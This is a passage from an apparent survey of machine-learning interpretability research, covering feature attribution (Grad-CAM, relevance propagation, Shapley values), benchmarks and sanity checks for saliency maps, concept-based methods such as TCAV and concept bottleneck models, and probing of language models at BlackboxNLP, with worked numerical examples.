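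The second test measured trust. Workers saw maps from two networks, AlexNet and the more reliable VGG-16, for images that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. Positive scores favour VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues report that VGG-16 seemed "slightly" more reliable with the older maps and "clearly" more reliable with theirs, but a gap of 0.27 is weak support for that distinction. A map can also lead people to trust the better network without correctly showing how either one works.

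The third test comes closer to checking the maps against the model. The researchers covered patches of an image one at a time, measured how far the class score changed, and compared the ranking of the patches with the ranking in the map. The correlation of 0.261 is an improvement but still weak, since identical rankings would give a correlation of 1. All three tests used the combined maps, so they don't show how well the plain heat map would have done.

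*Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms* (Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues, 2016), one of that year's two prize-winning papers, scores a feature by the model's average output over random inputs that have the same value for that feature. To test the method against a known answer, Vidovic and colleagues planted two patterns in artificial DNA sequences and trained a classifier to detect them. The method highlighted the letters of the planted patterns. On images of handwritten digits, blurring the pixels it ranked highest reduced the classifiers' performance faster than blurring random pixels. The drawback was that the running time rose almost exponentially with the number of samples.

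### Dividing up the output

The numbers in a Grad-CAM map are not shares of anything. In the example above they add up to 2.5, which has no fixed relation to the score for "cat". Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead divides the whole output *f*(*x*) among the pixels, so that the relevance scores *R*ₚ satisfy

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*).

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) contrasts relevance propagation with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. In a linear model that adds up *w*ₚ*x*ₚ over the pixels, the relevance of a pixel is *w*ₚ*x*ₚ and its sensitivity is *w*ₚ², so a pixel with weight 3 and value 0 has a relevance of 0 and a sensitivity of 9. In a photograph of a scooter, relevance propagation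 highlighted only the scooter, while sensitivity analysis also highlighted the empty street, because adding scooter-like shapes there would have raised the score.

In a deep network the method starts from the output and works back one layer at a time. A simple version of the rule gives unit *i* the relevance

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*w*⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₕ *x*ₕ*w*⁺ₕⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *x*ᵢ is the unit's activation, *j* runs over the units in the layer above, and *w*⁺ᵢⱼ is the weight between the two units, or zero if that weight is negative. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contribute 2, 1 and −1 to it. The rule passes down 4, 2 and 0. A more general version lets relevance be negative, and with its usual settings it passes down 8, 4 and −6. Both sets add up to 6, so no relevance appears or disappears between layers.

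Because the scores add up, researchers can total them over regions of an image. Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the box around each object. Most of it lay inside for aeroplanes and sheep, but a much larger share fell outside for chairs and sofas, which suggests that the network recognised furniture partly from the room. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists versions of the method beyond image networks, including some for LSTMs and for several kinds of classifier that are not neural networks.

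Different rules give different maps, however, and a rule isn't necessarily right just because its scores add up to the output. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved that in a common type of network, one of the original rules gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value. A black pixel has the value 0, so this rule always gives it zero relevance. But the black gap at the top of a handwritten 4 matters, because closing it would turn the 4 into a 9. The plain gradient marked that gap as important, while the relevance rule put almost all the relevance on the strokes of the digit. Vidovic and colleagues' method, like the plain gradient, gave high scores to pixels of this kind, such as those that would turn a 3 into an 8.

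Which method did better also depended on the data. The relevance map was very crisp on clean images but got worse as Kindermans and colleagues added random noise, while the gradient map stayed fairly stable. They concluded that each rule carries a hidden assumption about which variation in the data is noise, and they asked for benchmarks in which the relevant part of the input is known.

### Shapley values for two words

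Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, tried to settle the choice of rule by deciding first what properties the scores should have. Their explanation has the form

*g*(*x*′) = *φ*₀ + Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ*x*′ᵢ,

where *x*′ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is known and 0 if it is missing, *φ*₀ is the output when every feature is missing, and *φ*ᵢ is the credit for feature *i*. They require three things:

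- The credits and *φ*₀ add up to the model's output.
- Two features that always have the same effect get the same credit.
- If a feature raises one model's output at least as much as another's in every situation, its credit in the first model is at least as large.

Only one set of credits, called Shapley values, meets all three conditions. Peyton Young proved this in 1985 in game theory, for the problem of dividing a team's winnings among its members. If the features are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of feature *i* is the change in the output when *i* is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

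The invented model from the discussion of LIME gives "not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.3, "bad" alone 0.1, and a phrase with neither word 0.4. The two words can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| "bad" first | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.15 |

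The sum 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.15 is 0.9, which satisfies the first condition. "Bad" again gets a positive score, although on its own it lowers the output by 0.3, because the two words together produce 0.9 more than their separate effects would predict. The method splits this joint effect equally, adding 0.45 to each word's separate effect. The scores are therefore −0.3 + 0.45 = 0.15 for "bad" and −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35 for the other word.

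Averaging over orders soon becomes impractical, since ten features already have 3,628,800 orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear fit like LIME's produces the same values if an altered copy with *s* of the *M* features present gets the weight

(*M* − 1) / (C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*)),

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features out of *M*. The weight is infinite for the complete input and for the empty one, so the fit must match both exactly. In the example this fixes *φ*₀ at 0.4 and the sum of the two credits at 0.5. The best fit to the two one-word phrases is then 0.35 and 0.15 again. LIME's own weights gave 0.5 and 0.3 for the same model.

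On a decision tree with ten features, LIME's choice of weights reversed the direction of some effects compared with the Shapley values. With the same number of model runs, the new fit was much more accurate than averaging over a random sample of feature orders, both on that tree and on one that used 3 of 100 features.

The "unity" in the title refers to the finding that several existing methods approximate these values. Relevance propagation is one of them, and in Lundberg and Lee's analysis it uses zero to represent a missing input. This explains the trouble with the handwritten 4, since a black pixel has nothing to contribute if black means "missing". Their own method averages over the values a missing feature might take. Young's proof does not determine how to represent missing features, because it applies only after someone has decided what the model outputs without them. Two people who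 accept all three conditions can therefore get different Shapley values for the same prediction if they represent missing features differently.

Lundberg and Lee called their scores "expectation Shapley values" in 2016. Their main example explained an ensemble of 2,000 trees that uses tabular census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They found that marital status was the strongest predictor and took this as a sign that many people had reported a couple's joint income. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and extended the argument to six earlier methods.

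### Which inputs mattered and what the network computed

All these methods show which inputs mattered for an output, which is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a network recognises chairs by the room around them needs only an accurate map.

The methods don't show what the network computed from those inputs. Suppose a second model starts at 0.4, adds 0.35 if "not" is present and adds 0.15 if "bad" is present. It gives "not bad" the same score of 0.9, with the same Shapley values, as the model in the table. But it gives "bad" alone 0.55, where the first model gives 0.1. The explanation of "not bad" therefore doesn't show that the first model reverses the meaning of "bad" after "not", while the second only adds a fixed amount for each word. Explaining more phrases would expose the difference here, because there are few enough inputs to try them all, but that is rarely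 possible with images.

Grad-CAM uses the network's internals to compute a weight for every channel, but it then adds the channels together, so the map no longer shows which of them provided the evidence or what pattern each one detects. The maps of the hydrant locate the red and yellow parts, but they don't show how the network combined the colours with the question.

The one probing paper at the 2016 workshop, *Interpreting the Syntactic and Social Elements of the Tweet Representations* (J, Gupta and Varma, 2016), compared the internal tweet vectors of 13 models by how well classifiers could predict eight properties from them. Classifiers could predict a tweet's approximate length almost perfectly from an LSTM's vectors, scoring 99.8%, compared with 47.6% from a simple average of word vectors. The average had the best score for predicting which of two words came first, at 61.3%, even though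 averaging discards word order. J and colleagues suspected that the classifier was relying on the fact that some words usually come before others.

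## Tests of saliency maps and the use of concepts, 2018–2023

A saliency map can look convincing but misrepresent the network it describes. In 2018 researchers published three tests for such errors, and many popular methods did badly. Been Kim, an organiser of WHI, co-wrote two of the tests. That year, Kim and other colleagues also proposed explaining image networks through concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels.

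### What the workshops accepted

The table covers all 17 papers in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* and 10 papers from XAI in Action, a NeurIPS workshop on explainable AI held in December 2023.

| Label | WHI 2018 (17 papers) | XAI in Action 2023 (10 of at least 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Model: classical or tabular | 6 | 0 |
| Model: image network | 5 | 4 |
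| Model: recurrent or other pre-transformer text network | 1 | 0 |
| Model: transformer language model | 0 | 1 |
| Model: other or none | 5 | 5 |
| Method: interpretable by design | 2 | 0 |
| Method: feature attribution | 6 | 2 |
| Method: concept-based | 1 | 3 |
| Method: probing, intervention or sparse autoencoder | 0 | 0 |
| Method: user study, position paper or other | 8 | 5 |

Three of the 2018 labels are based on abstracts or full papers, and the others on titles and subject codes. Of the 2023 labels, eight are based on abstracts and two mainly on titles.

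In 2018, feature attribution made up 35% of WHI papers, up from 15% at the first two meetings. Image networks rose from 3% to 29%, while readable models fell from 36% to 12%. Each 2018 paper accounts for about six percentage points, so only large changes like these deserve attention. At least three of the six attribution papers examine existing methods instead of proposing new ones. The first invited talk that ICML lists, by Cynthia Rudin, was still about algorithms for interpretable models.

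Two of the 2018 labels are doubtful. The robustness paper tests explanations of image networks as well as tabular models. The only paper labelled concept-based generates sentences explaining why an image does not belong to a class, so it could also be labelled "other".

WHI 2020 has no column because its page on ICML's site lists the organisers and aims but no papers. The call, ICML's *Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2020), asked especially for practical applications and for tools suited to lawyers, policymakers or doctors. Its list of 13 topics includes one mention of deep neural networks, in brackets, as in the 2017 call, and no mention of language models.

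XAI in Action was the last large general workshop before the 2024 ICML meeting. According to its own page, it was about applications in fields such as healthcare, auditing and law. The schedule on the NeurIPS page lists 47 teams of authors but no paper titles. The table includes only the ten papers whose titles could be found in other records, so it is neither a full list nor a random sample.

The 2023 papers covered a range of subjects. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, found that the practitioners they studied didn't use explanations that trace an output back to training examples, because few knew of them. Martin, Besold and Kumari (2023), in *FRUNI and FTREE Synthetic Knowledge Graphs for Evaluating Explainability*, built artificial databases of linked facts to expose the failures of explanation methods.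 The music laboratory IIL (2023) describes a paper on explainable AI in live performance, and a NeurIPS search page (2023) lists a critical survey of whether explanations make AI fairer.

Only one of the 27 papers, *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), looked inside a transformer language model. It tried to describe automatically, in plain language, what a "text module" responds to. A text module is anything that turns text into a number, such as a component of a large language model. The method treats each component as a black box, so it goes under "other". That makes none of the 17 papers from 2018 and one of the ten from 2023, though the 37 unclassified papers may include more.

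### Deleting pixels and retraining

If a map marks the pixels that matter, deleting those pixels should hurt the network. But an image with thousands of grey holes looks unlike anything the network saw in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training a new network on the damaged images. Their procedure is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

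1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with a constant colour.
3. Train new networks on the altered images, five for each method and percentage, and measure their accuracy.

Deleting the top-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more when the ranking is better. Random deletion gives a baseline. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, networks reached 76.68% accuracy with intact images and 63.53% after losing a random 90% of the pixels, so most pixels are evidently redundant. Rankings from the plain gradient, from Guided Backpropagation and from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, did no better than random deletion. Averaging the maps of several noisy copies of an image didn't help much, but squaring the maps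 before averaging them helped a great deal.

Hooker and colleagues also checked the procedure on artificial data in which only a quarter of the inputs carried information. When they removed inputs in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone, as it should.

Others repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, because retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five percentages of removed pixels, with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. Grad-CAM was among the best. Integrated Gradients did poorly, although it satisfies formal conditions much like those behind Shapley values. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing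 pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

Defenders of these methods reasonably object that the test evaluates the wrong network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset more than whether it explains one particular model. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the left one. A correct map marks the left pixel, but a network retrained without that pixel loses no accuracy because it can use the right one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not fall until every redundant input is removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing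 pixels as a clue to the class.

Grad-CAM's good results may partly come from its coarse, smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not a whole missing patch. The 2021 paper tested this by smoothing its own method's maps, and their scores rose to about Grad-CAM's level.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) treats this as a general flaw. Blurring a finished map uses no further information about the network, so by the data processing inequality from information theory, it can't make the map more informative about the network. If the blurred map scores higher, the benchmark is measuring something other than how informative the map is. A version of the paper for the ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability reports this bias in both ROAR and a later variant, ROAD.

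### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether similar inputs get similar explanations. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), they measured how far an explanation can move when the input moves slightly. For an input *x* and an explanation *e*(*x*), written as a list of scores, they estimated

*L*(*x*) = max over *x*′ near *x* of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

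For example, if the input moves by 0.1 and the scores of two features go from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.7), the scores have moved by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. *L* is the largest such ratio that a search can find near *x*.

They computed these estimates at 100 test points on several standard tabular datasets. They compared methods with each other instead of setting a threshold, because how much stability is reasonable depends on what the explanation is for. Most methods were not robust. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but for a neural network their explanations could differ sharply between neighbouring points.

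One answer is mathematical. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved a limit on the ratio for two methods: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a variant of LIME for continuous data. The limit is

*L* = *G* / (2*σ*),

where *G* is the model's largest gradient and *σ* is the size of the noise. With *G* = 2, noise of 0.5 guarantees a ratio of at most 2, while noise of 0.1 guarantees only 10. The number of input features makes no difference. More noise buys more stability, but the explanation then averages over a wider region and says less about the single input that the user asked about.

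Another defence follows from the formula, in which steep models have a large *G*. A faithful explanation of a model that changes abruptly should change abruptly too. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) also ties the robustness of explanations to the smoothness of the model. Stability does not prove accuracy, since a method that returned the same map for every image would have a perfect ratio of 0.

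Instability is still a flaw when it comes from the explanation method itself. LIME's results, for example, depend on how it alters the input. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2023, when *ExpLIMEable* (Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues) presented a tool to help users explore it in medical images.

### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) presented the best-known of the three tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, at the main NeurIPS conference. They reasoned that a map that explains a trained network should change when the training is undone. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back one layer at a time. After each step they drew the maps again and measured their similarity to the originals. In a separate check they trained networks on randomly shuffled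 labels.

When the upper layers of the network became random, maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, although Guided Grad-CAM, the combined map, had done best in Selvaraju and colleagues' tests with people two years earlier. Some of these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network. Maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input changed partly. The signs of their scores changed, but the outline of the object remained visible because it was already in the input.

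Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). They argued that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves the lower layers working as before, and that channels with strong activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. A correct map should therefore change only in part. They also showed that meaningless noisy maps easily score well on these checks, because random noise differs each time it is generated.

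These are reasons not to rank methods by this test, but they don't justify trusting a map that barely changes when most of the trained layers are randomized. The test is better at identifying bad methods than at confirming good ones, and Adebayo and colleagues intended it as a minimum requirement.

Researchers still use attribution methods but have not agreed on a replacement. Peter Hase, who summarised 70 interpretability papers, complained that they rarely make clear whether the goal is to learn about one model, a family of models or the task itself, which makes their results hard to compare. ROAR and the weight test give conflicting results partly for this reason. Researchers kept proposing new measures, such as a "confusion matrix" for attribution methods in CVF's *The 2nd Explainable AI for Computer Vision Workshop* (2023). *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski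 and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023), presented at XAI in Action, argued that the scores are inherently inconsistent. The 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* calls attribution methods foundational for mechanistic interpretability and cites work from 2025 that still relies on ROAR, but it urges more caution in using such benchmarks.

### TCAV: scoring a concept

Even a correct map of a zebra doesn't show whether the stripes, the legs or the colour of the grass mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed to test such ideas directly. Their method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors:

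1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped fabrics and fences, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The vector *v*, of length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute *S* = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*. Here *a* is the photograph's activations at that layer, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for "zebra".
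5. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

*S* is a directional derivative. It measures how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny step in the striped direction.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the striped images all lie above the line 4*a*₁ + 3*a*₂ = 10 and the random ones below it. The direction perpendicular to this line is (4, 3), and dividing by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). Here are five invented zebra photographs.

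| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1, although its derivative is eleven times smaller.

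A score of 0.8 from five images could easily be due to chance. Even a boundary between two sets of random images has a direction that gets a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with many random sets and discarded a concept if its scores didn't differ significantly from those of these meaningless directions.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" (2018), which introduced TCAV, also compared the method with saliency maps on networks whose reliance on a concept could be measured. The researchers printed a caption on each photograph of a zebra, a taxi or a cucumber and trained several networks, varying how often the captions were wrong. A network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it had relied on the text. TCAV scores for the image and caption concepts closely matched this measure. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from the same networks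 picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment suited TCAV because the researchers knew in advance the only two concepts they had to compare.

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has collected images for. Its boundary can also capture something other than the intended concept. For example, if most of the striped examples are fabrics, *v* may partly represent cloth. The boundary is a probe, like the tweet classifiers of 2016. Unlike those classifiers, TCAV also uses a derivative to link the information to the output, but this link holds only for very small steps.

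### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, the concepts are part of the network's design. One part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the image, *c* = *g*(*x*), and another predicts the answer from that list alone, *y* = *f*(*c*). If the model wrongly predicts that a bird has a hooked beak, a user can correct that entry in the list and the model recomputes the answer.

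Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on two tasks. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the concept bottleneck model had an error of 0.418, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, it misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The effect of readability on accuracy varied with the data, as it had for rules and trees.

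A list of concepts is a useful explanation only if each entry means what its name suggests. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?*, Raman et al. (2023) changed parts of the input that should have been irrelevant to a concept, and the prediction for that concept still changed. A model may therefore predict "hooked beak" partly because of something elsewhere in the picture.

Two other papers at XAI in Action applied concepts to ordinary networks. In *GLANCE*, Kori et al. (2023) looked for causal relations among features and used a generator to visualize their effects. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcinkevičs et al. (2023) fine-tuned black-box classifiers so that users could correct the models' concepts, as they can with bottleneck models. On chest X-rays, these classifiers responded to corrections as well as bottleneck models and performed better, which weakens the case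 for building in the bottleneck.

The main practical obstacle is labelling. A lecture from the University of Cambridge (2025) notes that the original design requires training from scratch and concept labels for every training example. It presents later versions that add concepts to a finished network. Another successor, the concept embedding model, replaces each entry in the list with a vector,

*p***c**⁺ + (1 − *p*)**c**⁻,

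where *p* is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and **c**⁺ and **c**⁻ are learned vectors for "present" and "absent". The vectors carry more information than a single number and so help accuracy, but a person can't read them directly. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* still describes a persistent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and considers full interpretability often impractical for images.

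## Probing language models at BlackboxNLP, 2018–2025

Only one of the 33 full papers at the first BlackboxNLP, in 2018, clearly studied a transformer. In 2025, 27 of the 28 full papers did. The methods changed less. Probing, which trains small classifiers on a network's activations, was the main method of three papers in 2018 and four in 2025, while experiments that change something inside the network rose from none to six.

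Some of the same people took part in BlackboxNLP throughout, so changes there are less likely to come from a completely different group of participants than differences between WHI and a 2024 workshop are. Yonatan Belinkov reviewed papers for the first BlackboxNLP in 2018 and co-edited the proceedings of 2020, 2021 and 2025. Marco Baroni co-wrote papers for the workshop in all four years. In 2018 he studied whether recurrent networks can combine familiar words in new ways, and in 2025 he studied machine-generated prompts and unusual activations in large language models.

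### What the papers studied

| Label | 2018 (33 papers) | 2021 (42 of 43) | 2025 (28 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: classical or tabular | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model: image network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model: recurrent or other pre-transformer text network | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Model: transformer language model | 1 | 32 | 27 |
| Model: other or none | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Method: interpretable by design | 1 | 2 | 0 |
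| Method: feature attribution | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Method: concept-based | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method: probing | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Method: intervention on internals | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Method: sparse autoencoder | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Method: user study, position paper or other | 25 | 28 | 14 |

The 2018 labels come from the titles in *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* and, for 16 papers, from descriptions by Alishahi and colleagues. The 2021 labels come from abstracts in the *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks* (2021), except for one label based on a title. The 2025 labels come from abstracts in the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025). The table leaves out extended abstracts and the four 2025 papers from a shared task, a contest on a common benchmark. Translation transformers count as transformer language models, and speech networks count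 as "other".

"Other" is the largest group of methods in every year, mainly because many papers test behaviour without looking inside the network. In 2018, for example, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein removed the punctuation from sentences and found that the performance of neural parsers, which work out grammatical structure, fell more than that of the previous generation of parsers. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that language models that grade text had stronger biases, such as a preference for long answers, when the models compared two answers than when they graded each one alone.

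Feature attribution was the largest group in 2018 apart from "other", one paper ahead of probing. By 2021 it had fallen behind probing, but researchers kept publishing on it and raising doubts about it. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) swapped fewer than 10% of the words in a text while keeping the model's prediction the same. The word-importance rankings from LIME and Integrated Gradients then agreed much less with the original rankings. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proved that some recent rules for layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

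Several papers could reasonably have been labelled differently. Two of the 2018 titles mention learned representations without naming a method, so the count of three probing papers may be too low. A 2021 paper set parts of translation networks to random values and froze them during training. It is labelled "other" because it changes how a network learns, but it could also count as an intervention. Three of the four probing papers from 2025 combine probes with tests of behaviour or decode activations in some other way, so the small rise in probing means little.

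Searching for the word "probing" would give a different count. It occurs in six of the 2021 titles, but only two of those papers mainly train classifiers on activations. In the others, "probing" mostly means asking the model questions, as when Thukral, Kukreja and Kavouras (2021) tested whether models understand the order and length of periods of time.

### From recurrent networks to generative models

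Eight of the 2018 titles mention LSTMs or recurrent networks. The one paper clearly about transformers, by Raganato and Tiedemann, studied the encoder of a translation system. According to Alishahi and colleagues, Raganato and Tiedemann found information about syntax in every layer, while information about meaning was easier to decode from the higher layers.

Google released BERT in October 2018, too late for that year's BlackboxNLP papers. BERT is a transformer trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. It produces activations for every token in a sentence but is poorly suited to generating text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues presented *What Does BERT Look At?* at the next workshop, in 2019. By 2020 the change was clear from the titles. Of the 31 titles in the *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks* (2020), eight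 name BERT, four others mention transformers and only one names an LSTM.

The move to generative models, which write text one token at a time, came later. Of the 42 papers in 2021, 15 named BERT or a close relative in their title or abstract, while two named GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI. In 2025, only one of 28 named BERT. That paper, *From BERT to LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), compared BERT with newer language models at predicting Chinese classifiers, the words that go between a number and a noun. BERT did better, even after the researchers trained the newer models further on the task.

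The models studied at the workshop therefore changed twice, first between 2018 and 2020 and again between 2021 and 2025. Interventions became common only during the second change. The arrival of transformers alone can't explain this, because none of the 32 transformer papers in the 2021 count used an intervention as its main method.

### How probing works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property and collect examples with known answers, such as sentences whose subject is singular or plural.
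2. Run the network on the sentences and record its activations at one layer and one position. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the property from the activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on new sentences and compare that with baselines, such as always guessing the most common answer or probing a network that has had no training.

For a property with two values, the simplest probe computes

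*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))),

where *h* holds the recorded activations, *w* and *b* are what the probe learns, and *p* is its probability for "plural". Suppose there are two activations and training gives *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. A sentence with *h* = (1, 0.5) has a score of 2·1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so *p* is 0.82 and the probe predicts "plural".

Researchers probe different layers to see where information is easiest to read. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) did this for two relatives of BERT. Linguistic information tended to be in the deeper layers of ELECTRA and the earlier layers of XLNet, so results for BERT don't automatically carry over to similar models. They also warned about the common shortcut of training one probe on a weighted mixture of all layers and treating the weights as a measure of where the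 information is. Activations are larger in some layers than in others, which distorts the weights.

An untrained baseline matters because a probe can be accurate even on a network that has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and a more detailed grammatical tag. Probes on the activations of LSTMs with random weights were also quite accurate. A random network's activations still depend on which words are nearby, so a probe can use them to recognise a word and learn from its own training data that the word is usually a noun. Alishahi and colleagues noted in their report on the workshop that the probe itself may be doing the learning.

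### Control tasks and selectivity

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this problem in 2019. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be a "verb" and "run" always an "adjective". The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang then defined

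selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Here are two invented probes for parts of speech, both trained on the same activations.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 70% | 24 points |
| Larger network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The larger probe is more accurate, but it can also memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its 97% accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. The linear probe's 94% is better evidence because that probe memorises much less well.

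Selectivity deals with one shortcut, memorising individual words, and later workshop papers tried to rule out others. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, trained probes on easy examples and tested them on harder ones, where shallow cues should help less. Wu and Ettinger (2021) trained probes to detect one kind of grammatical oddity and tested them on other kinds. Only the newer transformers showed signs of representing oddity in general, and word position probably accounted for part of the result.

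Fayyaz and colleagues used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or a lot of data gets a worse score, even if it is eventually accurate.

### Why a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information

A probe can be accurate and highly selective and still detect something that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a network has two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and chooses between "is" and "are" using the score 3*h*₁, with positive scores favouring "are". Suppose *h*₂ is 1 after every plural subject and 0 after every singular one. A probe that reads *h*₂ identifies the subject's number correctly every time. But *h*₂ has zero weight in the score, so changing it would never change the verb.

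A word's vector encodes many facts about the word, and later layers may pass them along without using them for the task the researcher has in mind. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form the probe is too simple to detect.

TCAV, the concept method for image networks, deals with part of this problem by measuring how the output would change if the activations moved very slightly in the probe's direction. A more direct test is to change the activations and run the rest of the network.

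### Using a probe to change a network's hidden states

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP, used probes to study how an LSTM language model keeps track of whether a verb should be singular or plural. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer and singular. The researchers trained the probes to read the subject's number from the model's hidden states, the activations it carries from one word to the next. The probes showed how, when and where the model represented the number.

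Then they used the probes' mistakes to correct the model. When a probe read the wrong number from a hidden state, they moved the state a little in the direction that would make the probe more likely to be right, and let the model continue from there. For the simple probe above and a plural subject, a step of this kind is

*h*′ = *h* + *η*(1 − *p*)*w*,

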